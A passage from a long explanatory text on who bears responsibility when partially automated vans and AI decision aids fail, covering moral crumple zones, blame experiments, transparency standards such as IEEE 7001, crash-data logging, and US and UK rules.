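Suppose the system sounds an alert three seconds before the van would reach a stopped lorry. A driver who brakes after one second hits the lorry at about 32 km/h, and one who brakes after two seconds hits it at about 81 km/h. The manufacturer should plan for slow drivers, because testing only quick, alert ones could lead it to conclude that the task was almost achievable. If the alert comes 4.2 seconds ahead and one driver in ten needs more than two seconds to take over, then 10,000 of the manufacturer's 100,000 customers cannot do the task.

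Drifting out of a lane can leave the driver even less time. A van two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre a second, it reaches the line after 1.5 seconds. The driver has the full 1.5 seconds only if she notices the drift as soon as it begins, and a system that has failed to detect the lane markings may not alert her.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

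A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention.

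One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. No indicator showed that maintenance workers had left other valves closed two days earlier. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but chose not to shut the reactor down. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

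Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But they did not meet the knowledge condition, and the people who designed the control room and ran the plant could have done something about that. The presidential commission recommended a better interface between operators and machines, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without "human failures", a phrase newspapers could easily repeat.

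Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Brazil to France in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift), and the crew never recovered from the stall. Pilots can correct a stall by lowering the nose, and this crew had several minutes to do so, which made it easy to blame them. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing after the autopilot disconnected and left them in a situation that the automation normally prevented.

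Elish finds the main causes in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, yet the pilots were blamed. She attributes this to certification, the official process of approving aircraft equipment. Certifiers assessed the autopilot, but no certificate covered how pilots and autopilot worked together. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. A gap in an assessment can therefore affect who is blamed years later.

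Two famous accidents cannot establish how common moral crumple zones are. The term applies only where someone had limited control, so an assessor has to show what the operator could not know or do. The Tempe safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, is a mixed case. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she was a moral crumple zone only for the share of blame that her managers escaped.

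A liability sink is a similar idea from medicine. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues discuss clinicians who have the final say over an AI system's recommendation and may be liable for a harmful decision even if they could not examine how the software reached its advice. Elish's term draws attention to reputations and public accounts of an accident, while theirs concerns who has to pay. A court could find against a clinician even if her colleagues considered her blameless.

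Operators can also hide a system's faults by working around them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 26 safety drivers who coped with defective software by taking over early and swapping tips with colleagues. This probably prevented crashes, but it may also have made the software look more reliable than it was, because manufacturers and regulators could not see how often drivers had compensated for its faults.

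### Putting a human in the loop

Companies that sell AI products often promise that a person will check the output, which is called having a "human in the loop". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with past industrial disasters, argues that this moves liability to users and contractors while the providers disclaim responsibility for any later harm. In the paper's example, a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not have, and the nurse assigned to check its output is blamed instead of the chatbot for missing the error.

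The example is hypothetical, and Kroll and colleagues do not measure how often liability moves this way. But the capacity test shows how it could happen without anyone intending it. If the nurse receives 80 recommendations during an eight-hour shift and needs four minutes to compare each one with the patient's records, checking them all would take more than five hours on top of her other work, so she will accept most of them unchecked. The provider can still truthfully tell its customers that a nurse reviews every recommendation, and they may trust the product more because of it.

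Kroll and colleagues describe how factory owners and machine designers used to blame injuries on workers' misuse, and how designers later learned to build machines that would not run until the worker had completed the step that made them safe. Software could similarly withhold a recommendation until the nurse had entered the patient's current medicines. This would help only if her employer reduced the number of recommendations to what she could handle, since a required step that takes too long encourages people to enter anything the software will accept.

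### Four kinds of responsibility gap

In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci sort responsibility gaps by what is missing. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame for a harm | A van injures a cyclist although everybody did what one could expect of them |
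| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another why something happened | Neither the driver nor the engineer can say why the van swerved |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The approval authority cannot say why the system passed |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | The engineer does not realise that checking the camera in low sun is her job |

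An organisation can look for active responsibility gaps before anyone gets hurt, and the five conditions are mainly for finding them. Closing the two accountability gaps takes records and explanations. A culpability gap becomes visible only after a harm, but closing the other gaps will often prevent a culpability gap. If the engineer had known that the low-sun check was her responsibility, either the van would have stayed in its lane or an investigator could have asked her why she skipped the check.

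A culpability gap can remain even when someone is blamed. Beckers and colleagues use the term for crashes in which the driver gets most of the blame although she could do little to prevent them.

### Meaningful human control

One proposal for avoiding such gaps is meaningful human control, a standard that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. Its first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Its second, tracing, requires that responsibility for the behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system.

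If a driver wants to give a motorcyclist extra room but lane centring pulls the van back to the middle of the lane, the system fails to track her reason. Lawmakers are also among the relevant people, so a system that let her exceed the speed limit would track her reasons but ignore theirs. A manufacturer might claim to satisfy tracing by printing "the driver is responsible at all times" in the handbook. That statement names a human being but does not enable her to control the van.

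Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and co-authors later turned the two conditions into four properties that are harder to satisfy on paper alone. Designers must define the circumstances, including the moral ones, in which the system may operate, and keep it within them. People and the system need compatible representations of each other and of their surroundings. People must have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Finally, the system's actions must be linked to at least one person who is aware of being responsible for them. The third property overlaps with the time, means and authority conditions of the capacity test, and the fourth rules out an actor who has never heard of the duty.

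George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure some of this in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers repeatedly overtook other vehicles on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. The drivers used two kinds of automation. With haptic shared control, the driver and the system both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. With traded control, the system steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

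With shared control, the drivers reacted faster and kept more time between themselves and a collision. They felt less understood by the car when its steering conflicted with theirs, as George and colleagues had expected. The researchers had also expected feeling in control to go with faster reactions, but it went with slower ones. How often drivers intervened had no clear relation to how responsible they felt. In written comments, some said they felt more responsible when they distrusted the system or the situation was dangerous, and less responsible on monotonous stretches or when the wheel forced them into a movement.

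The car followed a fixed path whatever the driver wanted, yet some drivers had the impression that it had anticipated their intentions. A manufacturer could therefore tune the steering to make drivers feel understood and in control without giving them any more control, which would create overtrust in a new way. Questionnaires about perceived control cannot replace a test of whether drivers avoid the motorcyclist.

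George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. All the participants were students or researchers at one university, and the session lasted only about 90 minutes. Participants also knew that the system might fail, and it failed in every automated trial. Delivery drivers would probably react more slowly after three uneventful months, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an ordinary driver passes the time condition.

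### Whom people blame

Public opinion about blame affects what manufacturers fear and perhaps what juries decide. Awad and Levine (2020) report five experiments in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and intervene, and each could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100.

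In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course until the second one swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first experiment, that driver's blame rating was about 64 points higher than the other's, and it made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. In other versions, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both had made a mistake. Participants then blamed the person more than the machine.

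| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 points |

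The machine also received less blame when its partner was a person. As main driver in the first experiment, its blame score was 57 with a human partner and 68 with another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, found that participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference.

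Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers have made mistakes, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. Their experiments support this in that the person got more blame in all five, and in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups in the last one. The size of the difference is weaker support, because in the representative sample it was only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of what the previous group had shown in the same experiment. A difference that small might not change a verdict, and the participants did not have to reach one, unlike the mock jurors in experiments on medical AI.

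These experiments did not vary whether the person could have prevented the crash. Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 people with driving licences to test whether this affects how people assign responsibility. Each read one of five stories about a driver, Robyn, whose partially automated car suddenly asks her to take over. Depending on the story, Robyn has been watching the road, choosing a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. In every story, she fails to take over and the car crashes. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able she was to deal with the situation, then how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer were.

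Beckers and colleagues found that participants rated a distracted Robyn as less aware and, partly for that reason, less able to take control. Yet participants did not hold her less responsible when they thought her less able, or shift any responsibility to the car or manufacturer. In the study's model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below hers. It made no significant difference whether she had chosen to do something else or her mind had wandered.

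Many participants said Robyn chose to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required of her. Few mentioned how hard it is for people to supervise automation. The experiment did not tell them this, so it is unclear whether knowing it would have changed their ratings. About 80% of participants never or rarely drove a partially automated car. The comparison between short and long distraction is also weak, because Beckers and colleagues classed the daydreaming story as minutes of distraction, but its published wording says Robyn was inattentive for "a few seconds".

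People who would have to do the work themselves can judge in the same way. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance that does not require the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. If it crashed on a non-emergency trip, 21 (61.8%) would hold the crew primarily responsible, while eight chose the system or its manufacturer and five chose the fire department. For emergency trips, 19 (55.9%) chose the crew, even though respondents trusted the ambulance less in those conditions. The 18 who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85% of the responsibility.

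If a crew were treating a patient at the time of the crash, it would not meet the conditions of time and means. The respondents may have been thinking of their professional duty, or of today's ambulances, since only one had used a highly automated driving service. The survey covers a single station and cannot represent the profession. One respondent did see the danger, and was unwilling to switch the automation on if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened while it was in control.

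### Reasons to hold users responsible anyway

Beckers and colleagues' participants had a point about choice, because a private owner who buys a partially automated car, reads the warnings and switches the system on has agreed to supervise it. Her agreement shows that she knew of the duty, and it is a good reason to blame her for neglecting something she was able to do, such as keeping her phone in her bag. But agreeing to supervise the car does not show that she could take over within a second. The argument is also weaker for the delivery driver, whose employer chose the van.

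Blame may also deter carelessness. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* examines crashes reported by the Chinese media between 2015 and 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for vehicles with low-level automation and 9.8% for other vehicles, while speeding made up 24.0% and 13.1%, respectively. The figures do not show whether automation made drivers careless, careless drivers prefer such cars, or reporters ask more about distraction when a car has automation. In each case, though, some drivers were doing things they could have avoided, and the prospect of punishment might persuade them to stop.

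Deterrence works only on conduct that people can control. A fine may keep a driver from reading the news at the wheel, but it will not stop her mind from wandering or shorten her reaction time. If drivers always take the blame, the manufacturer also has less reason to pay for an earlier alert. The manufacturer's incentive matters most when the driver doesn't have time to act. Holding the driver responsible for reading at the wheel and the manufacturer responsible for the alert would deter both.

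Munch and co-authors consider some responsibility gaps welcome, and they are right about some cases. If the driver had no time to act and the manufacturer had tested everything it reasonably could, blaming nobody is better than blaming her because she was closest. But this argument is about culpability gaps. It doesn't justify leaving the low-sun check unassigned, and somebody still has to pay an injured cyclist's medical bills.

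## Designing transparency that supports accountability

An assessor judging whether a driver, fleet manager or manufacturer could have done their task needs evidence of what each knew at the time. A transparent system can supply that evidence after a crash. It can also help prevent crashes by correcting the user's expectations while it is running, but a design that does one of these well can still fail at the other.

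Uber's test car in Tempe recorded enough data for investigators to reconstruct its last six seconds in detail, but its alert came too late for the operator to prevent the crash. A van with the opposite problem might turn a dashboard light amber whenever its camera lost the lane markings, but store no data. The driver would know when to steer, but after a crash nobody could establish whether the light had come on.

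Aroyo and colleagues wanted systems "designed in a transparent manner that allows us to allocate accountability". They cited *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020), which sets out nine principles. Three of its four authors also co-wrote the overtrust agenda.

### Nine principles of transparency by design

The approach adapts "privacy by design", which asks engineers to build privacy in from the start and which later became part of European data protection law. Felzmann and colleagues argue that transparency involves both releasing information and a relation between the person who gives it and the person who has to understand it, within institutions that may or may not act on it. Their principles cover a system's design, its use and then outside scrutiny. The examples below apply them to the delivery drivers' lane-centring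 system.

| Phase | Principle | Example from lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Be proactive | Engineers decide how to tell drivers about lost lane markings before they write the software |
| Design | Treat transparency as an integrated process | The team documents how it collected and labelled its road images |
| Design | Suit the audience | Drivers get a short message, and the approval authority gets the test data |
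| Information | Explain which data the system uses and how | The manufacturer explains that the system steers by painted lines |
| Information | Explain and justify the decision criteria | It gives its reasons for allowing ten seconds of inattention before an alert |
| Information | Disclose risks and what reduces them | It names low sun and sharp bends, and what the software does about each |
| Management | Allow inspection and audits | Outside testers can run the software in unusual conditions |
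| Management | Respond to questions and concerns | A fleet manager who reports a fault gets an answer from a qualified person |
| Management | Report regularly | The manufacturer publishes figures on use and errors |

The principle about decision criteria contributes the most to accountability. If a manufacturer describes the ten-second limit, drivers learn how the alert behaves. Requiring the manufacturer to justify the limit also lets a regulator ask why it did not choose five seconds. Justification is sometimes possible even where description isn't. Experts may be unable to trace step by step how a large machine-learning system reached an output, but the people who chose its training data and accepted its error rate may still be able to justify those decisions.

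Felzmann and colleagues describe their framework as a tool for reflection rather than a set of technical instructions. They wrote it mainly for engineers, but applying the last three principles requires managers with the authority to admit auditors and answer journalists. A company adopting the principles would have to assign each one to someone. Felzmann and colleagues also recognize that too much transparency can confuse or disillusion the people it is meant to help.

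### When nobody can act on the information

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose criticism Felzmann and colleagues discuss, argue that making something visible achieves little if no institution is ready to use the information. On Wikipedia, for example, anyone can look up who made an edit, but a person who inserts a falsehood may never have to justify it or face a sanction. Uber's cabin recordings had the same weakness because supervisors had the power to act on them but rarely watched them.

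Disclosure can make matters worse by shifting responsibility to people who cannot fulfil it. Felzmann and colleagues point to privacy policies, which most people ignore because they can't make use of them. If a manufacturer adds a page on low sun to a 300-page handbook, it can later claim that the driver knew. The page may weaken her legal position without making her any better at handling low sun.

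Offering transparency may also contribute to overtrust. Felzmann and colleagues suggest that it can itself increase trust and loyalty, even towards a system that serves its users less well than a more opaque one would. For example, a buyer may be reassured by a safety report they haven't read.

These objections don't justify secrecy, but they are a reason for designers to ask who will read each disclosure and what that person can do next. A monthly count of steering corrections on each route supports accountability if it goes to a fleet manager who can forbid lane centring on the worst route. Posting the same count on a public website, with nobody assigned to read it, probably doesn't.

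### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE, an international engineering association, has tried to make transparency something an assessor can test. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, and *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) is the final version. The levels below come from the draft, so the final wording may differ.

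The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular recipient. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Each of five groups of recipients has its own scale from 0 (nothing) to 5. An assessor checks whether the feature required for each level is present. The levels for robot users and accident investigators are summarized below.

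| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
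| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each of the investigators' levels builds on the one before, but a designer can offer users level 2 without level 1. For the general public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. Safety certifiers need evidence that the designers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. At higher levels they may also get a simulation, the source code or the means to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses cover proof of certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, processes for ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails at level 4.

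Winfield and colleagues wanted the standard to go beyond ordinary practice, and in 2021 robots could not yet meet user levels 3 and 4. Language models have since made it much easier to answer "why did you just do that?" fluently, but an answer invented after the event would not meet the honesty requirement, however convincing it sounded.

One worked example is an invented robot teddy bear, RoboTED, whose risks include overtrust by the child and by the parents. RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual explaining these risks and both parents and children get an online visual guide. The assessment establishes that the manual and guide exist, but not that a child who has seen the guide trusts the bear any less.

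The minimum for compliance is also low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which a robot could do with just a manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a product complies, and want companies to state the level for every group. Otherwise a hospital might buy a robot because it "meets IEEE 7001" and find after an accident that the robot recorded nothing.

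The other example shows a better use of the standard. An invented company, nextVac, sets its transparency requirements before designing a cleaning robot for hospitals. It chooses level 3 for investigators and explains that it does not need level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Writing down why a level is unnecessary lets a certifier dispute the reasoning. A manufacturer of lane centring could hardly give the same reason, since its software has to interpret far more varied surroundings.

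### Who needs which information, and how soon

The standard's five groups leave out some of the people on a map of responsibility, such as fleet managers, and its levels do not set deadlines. The table below adds these people and deadlines for the lane-centring system, using invented entries.

| Who | What they need to know | Form | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, before use | Where the system fails | A short demonstration | Before she first switches it on |
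| Driver, on the road | Whether it is steering, and whether it has lost the lane | A light and a sound | Within a fraction of a second |
| Fleet manager | Which routes are unsuitable, and how often drivers correct the steering | A map and a count for each route | Before planning routes, then monthly |
| Motorcyclist nearby | That the van may be steering itself | A light on the outside (effect unknown) | While the van is in sight |
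| Manufacturer | Failures and near misses across all vans | Automatic reports with the software version | Within a day |
| Approval authority | Test results, and what an update changes | Data that it can check itself | Before approval and before each update |
| Investigator | What the driver and the system did before the crash | An unedited log and the means to read it | Saved at once, readable within days |
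| Court | Who made the relevant decisions, and what they knew | The log and dated design records | Possibly years later |
| Injured person | Whether the system was on, and who holds the data | A letter in plain language | Within weeks |

The deadlines range from a fraction of a second to years, so one document or display can rarely cover two rows. The court also needs records that no vehicle can produce. A log can show that the alert came after ten seconds of inattention, but only the company's files can show who chose ten seconds, which alternatives they rejected and whether anyone objected. If the engineer has left and nobody kept the minutes, even a perfect recording of the crash will not help establish her responsibility or her manager's.

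### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

The driver's rows are based on the assumption that better information leads to better reliance. Experiments on this have had mixed results. Winfield and colleagues describe it as an open question when transparency causes over-confidence, and they cite research in which tools for explaining a model had that effect.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people three kinds of task and an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Explanations did not improve the results further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

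A company can easily miss an effect like this if it measures only overall accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases and users accept 70% of its answers. When they reject an answer, their own judgement is right 60% of the time. Now suppose an explanation raises acceptance to 85% for right and wrong answers alike.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 68 |
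| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 17 |
| Correct decisions overall | 74 | 77 |

Overall accuracy rises by three points, and users also accept more wrong answers. The company could truthfully advertise the improvement. But if accepting a wrong answer could injure a patient, while rejecting a correct one only wastes time, the explanation has made the product more dangerous.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the system's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. The studies varied how difficult the task and the explanation were, and the reward for being right. The paper concludes that some earlier explanations may have failed because checking the AI's answer still took too much effort.

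Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this, including asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer and making them wait for that answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective one.

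The wording of uncertainty also matters. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with the system less and were more often correct, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

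All these participants answered questions on a screen with time to think, so the results are more relevant to the clinician with a diabetes predictor than to a driver at 110 km/h. Nobody can make a driver wait or write down her own decision before she takes the wheel. A display could show which lane markings the camera has detected, for her to compare with the road, but she would have to look away from the road to use it. For her, most of the explaining has to happen before the trip. The IIHS test of dashboard icons also showed that drivers misread simple displays, so a manufacturer should measure whether drivers intervene when the system fails, not just whether they like the display.

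### What a log must hold

Logs are for people who investigate a crash afterwards, but a recorder that stores only speed, braking and steering can produce identical records of two crashes in which the system and the driver behaved differently. Suppose a delivery van crosses the line in low sun and hits a barrier. In one version, the system loses the lane markings four seconds before impact and sounds an alert at once, but the driver has been reading her phone and touches the wheel only half a second before impact. In the other, the system loses the markings at the same moment but sounds no alert and keeps displaying "active". The driver is watching the road and also touches the wheel half a second before impact.

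To tell them apart, an investigator needs most of the following.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Mode, including failed attempts to switch the system on | Who was steering |
| What the dashboard displayed | Who the driver thought was steering |
| What the system detected and decided | Whether it missed the markings or steered wrongly despite seeing them |
| Time and type of each alert | How long she had to react |
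| Where she was looking, and whether her hands were on the wheel | Whether she was supervising |
| Steering force, pedals and buttons | Whether she intervened or switched the system off by accident |
| Software version and settings | Whether other vans have the same fault, and whether an update introduced it |
| Location, light and weather | Whether the conditions were ones the system was designed for |

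All of these entries must use the same clock. If the cabin camera's clock is two seconds behind the steering computer's, a driver who looked down one second after an alert will appear to have looked down one second before it. The investigator then couldn't tell whether the driver ignored the alert or missed it.

Even with a complete log, investigators cannot simply sort crashes into system errors and user errors. The driver in the second version made no mistake until the display misled her. The driver in the first version was reading her phone, but perhaps the system had never warned her about it in three months of similar trips. A recording of the last 30 seconds leaves out that history. The van could also keep a running count of trips, alerts and steering corrections, which takes almost no storage and would show how she might have learned to look away.

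In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. Winfield and colleagues consider such a recorder essential for autonomous systems, and the investigators' levels in IEEE 7001 follow the idea. Sensor data is not technically difficult to record, but recording the reasons for decisions is harder because it requires access to parts of the control software that outsiders normally cannot reach.

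The reasons a system stores for its actions are interpretations of events, and members of the IEEE working group worried that they could introduce errors or bias. If faulty software misclassified a shadow as a lane marking, its log might record the reason as "followed lane marking". An investigator could discover the mistake only by comparing that entry with the camera images, so the log should keep both.

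Existing rules for cars provide some of this transparency. United Nations Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. American rules specify what an event data recorder must capture if a car has one, chiefly the car's movements and the driver's use of the controls. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule lengthening the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20. Even so, many Level 2 cars, in which the driver is the main safeguard, have limited ability to record whether the system was on or what happened in a crash, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page.

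### Who controls the log and whom it watches

After a crash, the party with the most data is often one of the parties under investigation. A manufacturer may be the only one able to decode the vehicle's log, and may decide which extracts others receive. It could gain an advantage without falsifying anything, by releasing the seconds in which the driver looked away and describing the rest as irrelevant.

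A standard format, which IEEE 7001 requires at level 3 for investigators, lets somebody else read the file. The van could also send a copy to an independent body as soon as it detects a crash. To send less data, it could send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later alters a single entry, the file will no longer match the code. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the crash, but not whether the manufacturer chose never to record missed lane markings, so an approval authority would have to check the list of entries before the van goes on sale.

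Trade secrecy is a weak objection to transparency for most purposes in the information table, although companies may argue that logs and test data reveal such secrets. A driver needs to know that the system fails in low sun, and an investigator can read source code under a duty of confidentiality. Felzmann and colleagues accept that competitors could copy a fully open system and that attackers could learn how to sabotage it. They also describe work on systems whose properties a regulator can verify without seeing the code or the input data.

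Privacy is a harder problem. The fictional nextVac robot avoids it by recording no personal data, but a record of where a driver was looking is personal data by definition. A driver who works eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would be on camera for 1,760 hours a year. Her employer might use the footage to count her breaks, and she might respond by covering the lens.

The designer can store less data without losing what an investigator needs. Suppose the van continuously overwrites its recording and keeps only the two minutes around each crash or serious alert. With 30 such events a year, it would keep one hour of the 1,760 it records. It could store the direction of the driver's gaze instead of video of her face, and give the fleet manager only the number of alerts. Drivers should also be able to obtain their own records, because a log showing that the system gave no alert may be their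 best defence.

More supervision might have stopped the Tempe operator from watching television, but it could also have required someone to watch her whole shift. The chime that Uber added after the crash partly resolved this conflict, because an immediate alert corrects the driver without that monitoring.

### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025 and covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the system switched itself off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before impact. Unsuccessful attempts to switch the system on also count as the system being on.

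| | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days of learning of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle needed towing |
| Report by the 15th of the following month | Nothing | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000; or less damage, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |

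NHTSA explains that the reporting criteria are stricter for Levels 3 to 5 because those systems do more of the driving. But minor Level 2 crashes would be especially useful for studying overtrust. If a delivery van using a Level 2 system drifts into a barrier and needs towing, but the airbags don't deploy and nobody goes to hospital, the manufacturer does not have to report the crash. Ten such crashes in low sun could go unreported before one injures somebody.

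Companies must report an alleged crash even if they have not verified it, and a news story is enough to start the five-day reporting period. Those that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies must also report important new information they receive, but they do not have to seek it out.

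The previous version of the order set a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) defends the change to five days by saying that the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. Companies had needed staff on call at weekends, and most contacted the agency directly about notable crashes anyway. NHTSA also dropped duplicate reports and empty monthly reports. It now estimates that reporting takes all companies together 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The longer deadline probably does little harm if the vehicle saves its log automatically, but more if the data stay in a wrecked car that somebody may scrap.

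The published counts are easy to misread because they depend on how many crashes each manufacturer learns about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data may learn of a crash at once, while another may hear only if the owner complains. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance, but the first learns of 95 and the second of 40, the first appears more than twice as dangerous. NHTSA warns against such comparisons and does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. The order may discourage the monitoring it depends on, because a manufacturer that collects less data has fewer crashes to report.

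Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential as trade secrets: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA sees all three, and its lawyers can reject a request, but the public may lose the entries that would suggest whether a driver had used the system in conditions it was not designed for. The order therefore makes manufacturers more accountable to the regulator than to drivers, researchers or people injured in crashes.

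The current order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA has asked for approval to keep collecting the reports. However, Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), in July it invited comments on new guidance that would include what should happen after a crash, and the Transportation Secretary called for national data-sharing. These plans are mainly about driverless vehicles and would not oblige the maker of a partially automated van to record whether its driver had received an alert.

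## Making responsibilities binding in law

Ryan and colleagues found no known legal duty for Uber to check whether its test operator was watching the road. A responsibility model could assign that task to the company, but the company could drop it when money ran short. A law makes the task binding by giving someone the power to enforce it and setting consequences for neglecting it. Lawmakers can decide who owes the duty before anyone uses the system, or leave a court to decide after someone gets hurt.

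| Approach | Who decides, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name the roles in advance | Lawmakers and regulators, before use | UK Automated Vehicles Act, EU AI Act |
| Divide fault after the harm | A judge or jury, often years later | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
| Make the producer liable without fault | Lawmakers decide in advance who pays, and a court decides whether the product was defective | EU Product Liability Directive |

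A country can use all three at once, and a single lawsuit can combine the last two.

### Britain's named roles

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* regulates vehicles that can travel "autonomously", meaning that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody has to monitor it or the road in case they need to intervene at once. A minister authorises each vehicle. According to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the authorisation must specify how each self-driving feature switches on and off, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a person on board who can take over. The general standard is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

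The Act then assigns the work of the missing driver to other parties.

| Role | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Typically the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives, and giving regulators the information they require |
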